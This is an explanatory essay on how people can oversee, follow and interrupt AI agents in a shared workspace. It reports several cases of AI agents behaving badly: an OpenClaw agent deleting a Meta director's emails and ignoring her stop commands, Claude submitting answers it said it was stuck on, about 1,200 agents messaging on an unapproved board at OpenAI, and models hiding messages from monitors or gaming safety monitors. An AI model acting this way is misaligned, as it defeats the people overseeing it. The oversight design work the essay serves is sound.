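People who tire of requests can also turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with the permission checks bypassed. CFA UK, relaying another Anthropic study, reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. At least some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching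 the work.

An automated check can take over part of the reviewing. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic had earlier reported that the check missed about one in six of a small set of real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A request to "clean up" a set of code changes, for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

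This is also a routing mistake, because the check treats a decision as made when nobody has made it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An automated check is more useful for filtering requests before they reach Anton, so that he has few enough to read properly, than for replacing him.

### Where in the work to ask

If a person can answer only a limited number of questions well, it matters when in the work those questions come. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from literature search to finished paper. The study ran the system on ten machine-learning topics under seven schedules of human input. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

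| Schedule | Planned interventions | Papers produced, of 10 | Papers accepted | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human input | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Six chosen decision points | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

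Liu and colleagues report that 87.5% of the papers produced were accepted when people intervened at the six chosen points, and 50% when they intervened at every stage. The gap is smaller when all ten topics are counted, with seven papers accepted against five. Their text also gives higher intervention counts for these two schedules, 19 and 29.

One of the ten topics shows how a well-placed question can help. The task was to compare ways of testing a model on small samples. Without human input, the system planned eight methods, got the same all-zero result for each, and wrote the paper anyway. An automated check had flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The safeguard against invented figures also missed the problem, because the numbers were real measurements. With human input at the six points, the guidance included a request to verify that the methods gave different results,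 and the finished paper contained a usable comparison.

It is less clear why asking at every stage did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional interventions, most of which were bare approvals that added noise without information. Reviewer fatigue or carelessness can't explain the result, because the interventions were scripted. They also say that every schedule supplied the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the 23-stage schedule should have included everything the six-point one did. Each schedule covered only ten topics, so chance may account for part of the difference.

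The scores in the example above also warrant some caution because they came from the system's own quality check. *Agon* (2026), which describes a competing research system, cites a study in which AI reviewers scored manuscripts substantially higher than human experts did.

*PaperClaw* (2026) gives some evidence that good work may not need a person. A run with human feedback and a fully autonomous run both scored 7.0, though on different topics. Another autonomous run stalled before measuring anything and scored 3.0. On this evidence, human input mainly helps runs that are going badly. That would favor asking a person when work stalls or its results look odd, but a few papers on different topics aren't enough to establish this.

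### Can the agent judge when to ask?

Liu and colleagues chose their six points before the work began. In a shared workspace, agents also run into gaps that nobody foresaw and must decide whether to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. Human annotators had put three to five gaps in each task by removing facts, making requests ambiguous, or adding contradictions. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

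The agent could question a person simulated by a language model. If a question concerned one of the gaps, the agent received the missing information. Otherwise it learned only that the question was irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues measured two things. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concerned a gap. They combined the two in a score called Ask-F1:

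Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. It asked for 61% of the missing pieces of information, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

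These results overstate how often agents fail in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the answers, and an agent that resolved three of four gaps still failed the task. The models also date from early 2026. In a newer ranking by Scale Labs, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. These scores may not measure the same thing as the percentages of solved tasks, so they don't show how far agents have improved.

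A team can learn more about routing from how the agents failed. The GPT models usually went ahead on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Gemini asked many questions that were too broad to help. An instruction to ask when in doubt might help an agent that recognizes its doubts, but not one that fails to notice missing information.

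An owner has to remain reachable after approving the plan, because the agent can't ask about everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and no database access, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%, since most gaps became visible only during the work.

Training can improve an agent's judgment. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. But the penalty has to reflect how disruptive an interruption is to the person, which varies. Anton might welcome a question on a quiet day but not when twelve agents are waiting for him.

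A workspace can also adjust how often it asks a person questions, based on their past answers. Liu and colleagues' system has a feature called SmartPause that stops more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled the system and less often where the researcher has usually approved. This saves time if the approvals were carefully considered. But if Anton has been approving requests without reading them, the system will treat his inattention as agreement and consult him even less. None of the seven schedules tested SmartPause separately.

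There is a strong case for asking people about fewer routine steps. Long queues of requests delay the important ones along with the trivial ones, and the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The evidence for letting agents choose which questions to drop is much weaker. People could reasonably decide in advance which kinds of action always go to an owner, such as deletions and messages to customers, and leave the agent some discretion over the rest. Someone should also review a sample of the decisions agents made without asking, because nobody is notified when an agent fails to ask a question.

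The telephone rule is one of the actions that always need an owner. The mapping agent's own test had found no errors, so a system that requests approval only when the agent is uncertain would probably have allowed the rule. Requiring approval for any change that discards part of a customer's data would have sent it to Anton, however confident the agent was.

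## How can people follow what the agents are doing?

Some faults never reach an approval gate, because the agent has no doubts and no rule covers the case. Someone has to notice them, and Anton can do that only if he can follow work he isn't doing himself.

### How colleagues keep track of one another

Two people sorting photographs at the same table seldom have to ask each other what they are doing. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2002) call this knowledge *workspace awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of how someone else is interacting with the shared workspace. They drew on earlier research and their own observations of people at tabletops, in offices and in control rooms, and wrote for designers of software that two to five people use at the same time.

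Their framework divides workspace awareness into elements, each of which answers an everyday question. The right-hand column of the table applies these elements to agents.

| Element | Question about a colleague | What a person needs to see about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and identity | Who is here? | Every agent now running, including those that other agents started |
| Authorship | Who is doing that? | Which agent made a change, and at whose request |
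| Action | What are they doing? | The current step, and when the agent last did anything |
| Intention | What goal is that part of? | The task, and the reason for this step |
| Artifact | What are they working on? | The file, record or rule, with its version |
| Location | Where are they working? | The system, and whether it is the live one or a test copy |
| Gaze and view | Where are they looking, and what can they see? | Which entries the agent has read, and when |
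| Reach | Where can they change things? | What the agent's permissions allow |
| History | How and when did this get to its present state? | A dated log of changes |

What a participant can change needs more attention with agents than with people at a table. Someone who has only seen a copying agent add records may not realize it can also delete them.

It is also harder to tell which agents are present. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organizations to give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, so that people can trace an action to the copy that took it. They also warn that when someone shuts down an agent that has delegated work, the agents it started may keep running unseen. A participant list that the team typed in beforehand won't include those agents.

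A screen that showed every row of the table for every agent would be unreadable. Gutwin and Greenberg advise designers to match the amount of detail to how closely the participants work together, and to leave out whatever never changes. The copying agent always works between the same two databases, so the screen can leave out its location. But Anton needs to see the mapping version, because it changed at 12:30.

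### Agents have no body to watch

People pick up much of this information by watching each other. Gutwin and Greenberg cite a study of flight crews in which pilots spent over 60% of their time looking at a partner's display while the partner was using it. When a captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and doesn't have to be told. People also learn from changes in the objects themselves. In an air traffic control center in Calgary, a controller who couldn't follow everything a colleague did could still see an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed".

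People can't watch an agent work as they would watch a person's hands, so they have to rely on messages and on the changes it makes to objects. Software can partly compensate by generating its display directly from the agent's actions. For example, if the copying agent's call to the database triggers the line "writing batch 61", the line will appear every time the agent makes that call. If the agent writes its status line as a separate step, the line may not match what the agent has done.

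Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and coordination in shared workspaces*, similarly preferred that people pick up information from the shared document itself, after studying people who used a shared text editor. This avoids three problems they saw with separate status reports: the writer does extra work for other people's benefit, has to guess what those people will find relevant, and often puts the report where they can't easily get at it. In the editing sessions, people moved unpredictably between working alone and focusing together on one item, and they relied on their awareness of the rest of the group to do so.

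### Action, purpose, next step and evidence

"Copying in progress", the status on Anton's board, is too vague for someone who may have to step in. He needs to know four separate things. At 14:00 on Saturday, a better entry for the copying agent could read:

- *Action*: writing batch 61 of 120 to the new database, using version 3 of the mapping.
- *Purpose*: version 3 shortens telephone numbers because Sales wants them displayed in the local format.
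- *Next step*: batch 62, at 14:03.
- *Evidence*: batch 60 has 2,000 records in the new database; telephone numbers match version 3, but nobody has compared them with the old database.

Anton can't tell from the action alone whether the short numbers are a fault or something a colleague asked for. Once he knows the purpose, he can see that the rule goes further than Sales needed. He can see from the next step that he has three minutes before the agent starts on another 2,000 records. The evidence has to include both things the check compared. All 2,000 records in batch 60 could pass a comparison with version 3 and still lack their country codes, because version 3 removes them.

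An agent's purpose is harder to establish than its actions. Software can record a database call as it happens, but the reason for it has to come from something the agent or a person wrote. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on, though they still consider that reasoning one of the best available guides to why an agent did something. They also suggest logging each request along with how each agent interpreted it. If the mapping agent had logged that it took "local format" to mean "the last ten digits", a reader could have spotted the mistake before it affected any copying.

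Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their elements of workspace awareness because people can observe the present and the past but can only infer what comes next. An agent can make that inference a little easier by writing out its plan before it starts. The plan is still a forecast, but software can compare each action with it and flag any departure.

### More information costs the reader time

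Dourish and Bellotti worried about the burden that status reports place on the people who write them. Agents nearly eliminate that burden, because an agent can produce a report every ten seconds for little money, but people then have many more reports to read.

People using groupware struggled because the software showed them too little of what their colleagues were doing. Gutwin and Greenberg contrast shared tasks such as sorting slides on a table with flying a fighter jet, where a pilot has more information than anyone can take in. A person with several fast agents can have both problems at once, because a screen can be full of messages and still not show the change that matters.

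Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which comes from research on pilots, says that a person has to perceive what is going on, understand what it means for the task, and foresee what will happen next. Gutwin and Greenberg build on this definition. Putting more on the screen helps only if the person failed to perceive something, and it can make the situation harder to understand because the person has more to sort through.

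If the log of the copying job had one line for each of the 240,000 records, Anton would need 667 hours to read it at ten seconds a line. With one line per batch, he would need 20 minutes. But the shorter log wouldn't help him find the fault, because it would list batches 31 to 60 as complete, just like batches 1 to 30.

A more useful display would show the share of values in each field that the copying had changed. For telephone numbers, that share would be zero up to batch 30 and then jump. Anton could see the jump in seconds, and the team could have set up the display without guessing that telephone numbers would be the problem.

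### Full logs and summaries

People can use a full log to answer questions that nobody thought of beforehand, if they have time or good search tools. A summary is faster to read, but it contains only what a person or program selected as important.

If an agent misunderstands a request, its summary of its own work is likely to repeat the misunderstanding. The mapping agent would probably have reported the telephone format as "updated as requested", because the change matched its interpretation of the request.

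A summary is therefore a set of claims that somebody needs to check. To find false claims, a reader can pick a few sentences and look up the log entries behind them, which is practical if each sentence links to its entries. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a long series of summaries are wrong. The chance that ten claims picked at random include at least one wrong one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To have a 90% chance of finding the one bad sentence in a day's summary, the reader would have to check 45 sentences. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find a single bad sentence, but a reasonable way to learn over several weeks whether an agent's summaries are reliable.

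They also can't show what a summary leaves out. To find omissions, the reader has to pick some entries from the log and judge whether the summary should have mentioned them.

Summaries of summaries need more care because repeated rewriting can lose facts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After each rewrite, the same model tried to answer ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers.

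The rate probably doesn't apply to a workspace in 2026, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and a humorous rewrite is more likely to distort facts than a progress report is. But a coordinating agent that sees only other agents' summaries can't recover facts those summaries left out. Its report should link to the original log entries so that readers can bypass the summaries.

A second model could write or check the summary, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had few possible answers. Ordinary software can count some things directly from the data, such as changed values or failed records, and those counts are safer to rely on than either model's account.

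### Testing whether people can follow the work

Showing people an agent's plans and logs doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. Claude Code users often reject the agent's plans, but some of the rejected plans may be sound and some of the accepted ones faulty. Measuring how well people catch errors therefore requires knowing where the errors are.

Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work that people review and counting how many they catch. A team can also give reviewers plenty of time to work out the right answers to old cases, then compare those answers with what people catch under their normal workload.

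They also recommend giving reviewers a finished piece of work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The team records how accurate the reconstruction was, how long it took, which handoffs the reviewer missed, and how confident the reviewer was. Confidence matters because a reviewer who is wrong but certain has no reason to look further.

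For the customer records, Anton could ask a colleague to work out from Saturday's record which batches need repair. The right answer is 31 to 60. If the colleague finds it in 40 minutes, the record is good enough for planning repairs on Monday but not for stopping the damage, because the copying agent finishes another 13 batches, or 26,000 records, in that time.

### Shorthand between agents

People can follow agents' messages to one another only if they are in a language people can read. Today's models mostly write and reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text. Reid and colleagues regard this as partly luck and warn that training models for better performance may erode it. They cite the system card for Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, which discusses the model's tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after such training.

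Schroeder de Witt and colleagues described a tension between efficiency and readability. Compressed messages, conventions that develop through use, and shorthand for particular roles can make agents more efficient, but they also make the agents' work harder for people to follow. Human teams develop shorthand too, such as the abbreviations in doctors' notes, but a newcomer can usually ask a colleague what an abbreviation means and pick up the rest in a few weeks.

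Some evidence suggests that shorthand can improve agents' performance. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT agents played a game in which one agent described a picture and another had to identify it. With descriptions of about ten characters, agents told to develop an efficient language scored 0.89 on pictures of flags, compared with 0.79 for agents using natural language. The agents told to be efficient also invented words, even when they had room for longer descriptions. Because they were following instructions, the result doesn't show that agents in an ordinary workspace would start using shorthand on their own.

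The evidence for such drift is thinner. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent that objected to English as wordy, ambiguous and expensive, and proposed a notation built from 256 logical symbols. To people it looked like a puzzle or an early programming language. One proposal doesn't show that agents commonly invent notations, or that this one would have saved anything.

Reid and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that agents hand over work on a form with readable fields for the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant context. Forms can help the agents too. In their example, an assistant uses free text to ask a booking agent for a flight and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent guesses, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request had been on a form, the empty field would have prompted the booking agent to ask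 for the airport.

However, if the receiving agent works from a block of shorthand attached to the form rather than from the form's readable fields, those fields are only a summary of the message and may be wrong or incomplete. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk when an agent has to add a readable justification to unreadable work, since the justification may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

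Paraphrasing deals with this more directly. A separate program rewrites each message in ordinary language before passing it on, so the receiving agent has to work from the same text that a person can read. Rewriting also breaks many, but not all, hidden codes that depend on exact wording. However, it adds a step to every handoff, and details can get lost in the rewrite.

Diagrams of which agents pass information to which can also help people find the messages worth reading, as can search tools that group similar events across many logs. Reid and colleagues advise developers not to reward agents during training for good scores from a program that monitors readability or safety, because the agents may learn to score well while continuing the behavior the program should catch.

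Reid and colleagues leave open whether every action has to be readable. In a shared workspace, it seems reasonable to require plain language for anything participants send each other and anything someone would need in order to take over, and to be less strict about an agent's intermediate calculations. Anton's agents would lose little under this rule, since most of their communication with each other consists of a batch number and a mapping version.

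Messages that people can read may still contain hidden ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe research in which language models hid messages in innocent-looking text, and argue that some coordination between agents may be undetectable even to an observer who sees every word. They therefore recommend limiting what agents can access and use, which reduces the possible harm whether or not anyone detects the coordination.

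### Work that bypasses the workspace

Gutwin and Greenberg limit workspace awareness to events inside the workspace, and software can show only those events. If a salesperson calls Ruth, or a colleague gives an agent instructions in a private chat, nothing appears on the board unless someone records it. If the board shows no new activity, the agents may be idle or busy somewhere else.

Agents can do a great deal outside the shared workspace. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July 2026 involving agents at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. At ten seconds per item, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all, or nearly five 40-hour weeks.

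The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had some 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. Their data also lacked a small part of the communication of the agents they were investigating. Few teams will face anything on this scale, but the investigation shows that people need tools to make much use of even a complete log, and that they depend heavily on those tools even though they can't fully trust them.

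Anton can look for unrecorded work by comparing the workspace with records that the agents don't write. The new database keeps its own log of every change. If that log contains 63 batches and the workspace lists only 60, some batches were copied without being recorded in the workspace. He can trace them to a particular agent only if each agent has its own account, which is one reason Reid and colleagues advise against shared credentials. Software could compare the two records every few minutes and alert him only when they differ. This check would cover only the database, so he would also need the network's records to find out whether an agent had sent customer data outside the firm.

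## What allows a person to step in at any point?

When Anton notices the missing country codes at 14:00 on Saturday, the only control on the board is a pause button. But a comment to the mapping agent might be enough, or he may have to reverse the last ninety minutes of copying, and the software needs a different feature for each.

### From a comment to a stop

The lightest intervention is a *comment*, such as a note under the mapping that telephone numbers must keep their country codes. A colleague would eventually find the note, but an agent receives it only if the software delivers it. The workspace therefore has to attach the comment to the right entry, pass it to the agent before its next step, and show Anton how the agent interpreted it. When steps are long, the comment may arrive late. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), a September release of an open-source agent that people run on their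 own computers, shortens the wait on some connections by letting users correct the AI model GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response.

*Changing a goal* affects more of the work. Suppose Ruth decides on Saturday to move only customers who have bought something in the past three years. The workspace needs a record of which tasks depend on the goal, so that it can send the new version to all three agents and remove unnecessary tasks from the queue. Somebody also has to decide what to do with the records already copied. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how agents that work on websites handle such changes. It records a complete run, replays it up to a chosen fraction of its length, inserts a new message from the user, and lets the agent continue. A later change may leave the agent with more finished work to adapt or reverse.

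A person can *refuse* an action only if the software holds it until they answer. An approval gate does this, as long as it doesn't treat silence as consent. The refusal should also cover the effect, not just one command. If Anton refuses a command that empties a table, the agent's password shouldn't still let it delete the rows one by one.

A *pause* needs a safe stopping point. If the copying agent halts mid-batch, the new database may contain 1,100 of the 2,000 records. The usual remedy is to write each batch as a *transaction*, which the database either completes or discards as a whole. The agent can then stop after the current batch, which takes at most three minutes, or abandon that batch immediately. It must also save a *checkpoint* (a record of the last finished batch, the mapping version and any unanswered requests) so it can resume without repeating or skipping anything.

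To *take over*, Anton needs a readable version of that checkpoint and permission to make the changes himself. The workspace must also keep the agent from writing to the same entries while he works on them. When he hands the task back, the agent must reread the entries, because its earlier plan may no longer fit them.

An action is harder to *undo* the further its effects have spread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "canvas" products, in which the person and the agent can both edit a document next to the chat. These products keep a revision history, so the person can return to any earlier state. That works well for a document, but if Anton returned the whole workspace to 12:30, he would also lose every good change since then. He needs to reverse batches 31 to 60 and keep the rest. For anything that has already left the system, such as a message to a customer, he can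 only send a correction.

A *stop* order has to reach the most places, including sub-agents and any jobs waiting in a queue or scheduled to retry. Agents often delegate work to sub-agents; *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code did so at least once in 48% of its sessions.

One way to stop all of a task's jobs is to label each job with the task it belongs to. When someone stops the task, the workspace marks it as canceled, and every agent checks for that mark before each step. The workspace also withdraws the task's passwords and permissions, which blocks an agent that never checks. It should then list which agents have confirmed the stop and which have not. A restart can also resume stopped work. The September version of OpenClaw resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a crash, but software with this feature has to record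 whether a task crashed or a person stopped it.

The agents also need a rule for whose orders to follow if, for example, Anton pauses the copying and Ruth, worried about Monday, resumes it a minute later. Conflicting orders contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002. A sensible rule would let anyone on the team pause a task but only its owner resume it, because an unnecessary pause usually just delays the work, while failing to pause can lose data. The rule needs exceptions for when stopping is dangerous. If someone stopped the work halfway through the switch on Sunday evening, some of the sales staff could be using the new database while others were still changing the old one.

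### An instruction in the chat and a limit in the software

Anton can tell an agent not to delete anything, or he can take away its permission to delete. The instruction works only while the agent still has it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Removing the permission prevents deletion even if the agent has lost the instruction, as long as the agent has no other way to delete.

*FigmaEval* (2026), a test of agents that produce designs in the program Figma, uses limits of the second kind. Each agent can reach only one assigned file, through four tools, and a controller outside the agent ends any run still going after 90 minutes. These limits keep the agent out of other people's files, but they are coarse. One of the tools lets the agent change almost anything inside the assigned file, so the limits can't prevent a bad design.

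A case from February 2026 shows what can happen without such a limit. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox it began deleting messages, and the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it didn't stop until she "killed all the processes on the host".

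The reports agree on these events, but they all draw on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm her account. They differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

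The cause is also less certain than the events. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue believes the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can process at once. Her instruction to wait would have been lost in the process. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the later stop commands failed, since those were new messages.

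404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". A fairly simple remedy for the first failure is to let the agent read her email but not delete any of it until she has approved a list of deletions. The trust she gained from the test inbox was a poor substitute for this restriction, because that inbox was too small to show what happens in a very long conversation. The agent later apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the software could lose that promise when it shortened the conversation.

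The stop commands needed to work without the agent's cooperation. In a test version released the same week, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases that the software treats as an order to stop, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages. The phrase has to be the whole message. This avoids halting the agent when someone writes "don't stop until you've finished", but a frightened user may well write a longer sentence, which wouldn't stop it. A button is safer because users don't have to remember an exact phrase.

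### The time condition

Yue knew what was wrong and what to do about it, but emails kept disappearing while she ran. An intervention prevents an irreversible effect only if

notice + understand + decide + halt < time to irreversible effect

All times start when the agent schedules the action. "Halt" covers everything from the person's decision until the action can no longer happen, including running to another room, if needed.

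Suppose Anton has given the agents general permission to remove duplicates after the switch. The checking agent schedules 3,000 records for deletion that share a telephone number with another record, but many belong to different members of the same household. The workspace delays every deletion by ten minutes.

| Case | Notice | Understand | Decide | Halt | Total (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
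| Anton notices after 4 minutes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | He cancels with 1.5 minutes left |
| He notices after 6 minutes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | He is half a minute too late |
| He notices after 6 minutes, but the alert shows sample records | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 | He cancels with 1.5 minutes left |
| He notices after 4 minutes, but the agent halts only between batches | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 | He is one minute too late |

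A person can stop an action in time only if they notice it early enough and the halt is fast enough. Noticing is often the least predictable part. If Anton gets no alert but looks at the board every ten minutes, the deletion countdown may start at any point between two looks. He needs 4.5 minutes for the other steps, so he succeeds only if he looks within the first 5.5 minutes of the 10-minute countdown, which happens 55% of the time. With a 15-minute delay he would always be in time, assuming he spots the entry on his first look. A team can therefore base the delay on how often somebody actually checks.

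Delays suit actions that nobody is waiting for, such as deleting duplicates, which can usually wait an hour. They help less with damage that builds up gradually, as when the telephone rule spoiled records for ninety minutes before Anton noticed.

*Staged release* limits this kind of damage by applying a change to a small part of the work first. If the copying agent had used version 3 for one batch and then waited thirty minutes, the fault would have affected at most 2,000 records instead of 60,000. The wait would have delayed the job by half an hour, and the job had until Sunday evening. But someone, or some software, has to compare that batch with the old database during the wait, or the same damage will start half an hour later. An optional updater that OpenClaw (2026) added in February similarly installs stable versions after a delay that differs between computers, so the company or its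 users may discover a faulty version before every computer has it.

Reversible actions give people the most time to step in. If "delete" only hides a record and the database removes it after thirty days, Anton has thirty days instead of ten minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that figure is roughly right, a team could hold or review every irreversible action without slowing most of the work. The estimate is rough at best because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. In addition, nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight that nobody can reverse.

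### How often people interrupt running agents

The same Anthropic study measured interruptions in Claude Code by *turn*, the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted 5% of turns. Experienced users, who more often let the agent work without approving each action, interrupted about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often, although their rate is nearly double that of new users.

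Most turns are also too short for anyone to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, less time than Anton needs to understand one alert. But the longest turns have grown. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help, and 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves. Changed requirements accounted for 5%. Stopping an agent is therefore often a way to give it information or take over part of the work, which calls for a checkpoint more than an emergency brake. (Claude sorted the reasons here too.)

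Baumann and colleagues provide a check from outside the company. Their data run to September 2026 and cover almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They objected about ten times as often after the agent had finished (another 45.7% of turns), for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Waiting to object does little harm when nobody has used the code yet, but it would not help if the agent had deleted something.

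Baumann and colleagues studied developers who had chosen to log their sessions in public projects, and an AI model classified the objections. Neither study covers teams in a shared workspace, where several people may each assume someone else is watching.

A low rate of interruption is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That decline probably reflects better work by the agent, but elsewhere a similar decline could mean that people have stopped checking the agent's work. Planting known errors can help a team tell which is happening.

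### Designers and an agent on one canvas

People may also interrupt less because interrupting the software has bad consequences for them. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this from the first of two studies of professional designers. Ten designers worked on web pages in Figma beside an agent that took spoken requests. The agent worked in cycles of up to ten steps. In each step, it chose one of 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle, performed it on the canvas, and compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had fulfilled its plan.

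Watching these steps let all ten designers anticipate what the agent would do next, and several spotted misunderstandings before it had finished. Many wanted to join in and show the agent what they meant. But the comparison covered the whole canvas without separating the agent's changes from the designer's. If a designer enlarged a heading during a step, the agent might mistake the new size for a flaw in its own work and change it back. Designers who ran into such conflicts stopped intervening while the agent was working and saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten also said that earlier agents had made them reluctant to interrupt.

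For the second study, Son and colleagues built a new agent, CLEO, with three additions. One records what the designer changed while the agent was idle. Another separates the designer's changes from the agent's during a run and summarizes each. The third revises the agent's plan before the next step, but only if the designer's edits conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. CLEO gives the designer's edits priority. Designers could also add a spoken instruction, which the agent took up at its next step, or press a button to end the run.

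Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks, and the researchers then interviewed them using recordings of their work. In 86 of the 255 turns (33.73%), the designers worked concurrently with the agent. They edited the same element as the agent, completed a task it hadn't reached yet, demonstrated a change, or copied its unfinished work to use elsewhere. They gave new instructions in 26.67% of turns and ended the run in 7.06%. One turn could include several kinds of intervention.

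The designers tended to end the run when they didn't know how to correct the agent or thought it couldn't do the task. Good ways to make small corrections may therefore reduce the number of stops and the unfinished work they leave behind. Four designers sometimes left a problem alone after noticing it, because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden.

The two studies don't prove that people intervened more because CLEO tracked their edits. CLEO had other new controls, the participants and tasks differed, and the first study has no comparable count of turns. Son and colleagues didn't vary the agent's speed or ability. The second study lasted two days, with only one day of design work, so it can't show whether people would keep working this way once they were used to the agent.

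CLEO's design would need changes for a team, because it has one user and can put that user's edits first. In Anton's workspace, a salesperson's edit to the telephone rule and Anton's correction of it would both be edits by people, so the agent would have to know which of them owns the mapping. CLEO also adjusts its plan between steps, which is soon enough for a rectangle but may be too late for a command that sends 10,000 emails. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent could pause when someone's cursor approaches the element it is working on. They haven't tested this, but the agent would pause sooner, before the person has finished deciding.

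### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these controls for *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes certain systems used in hiring. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

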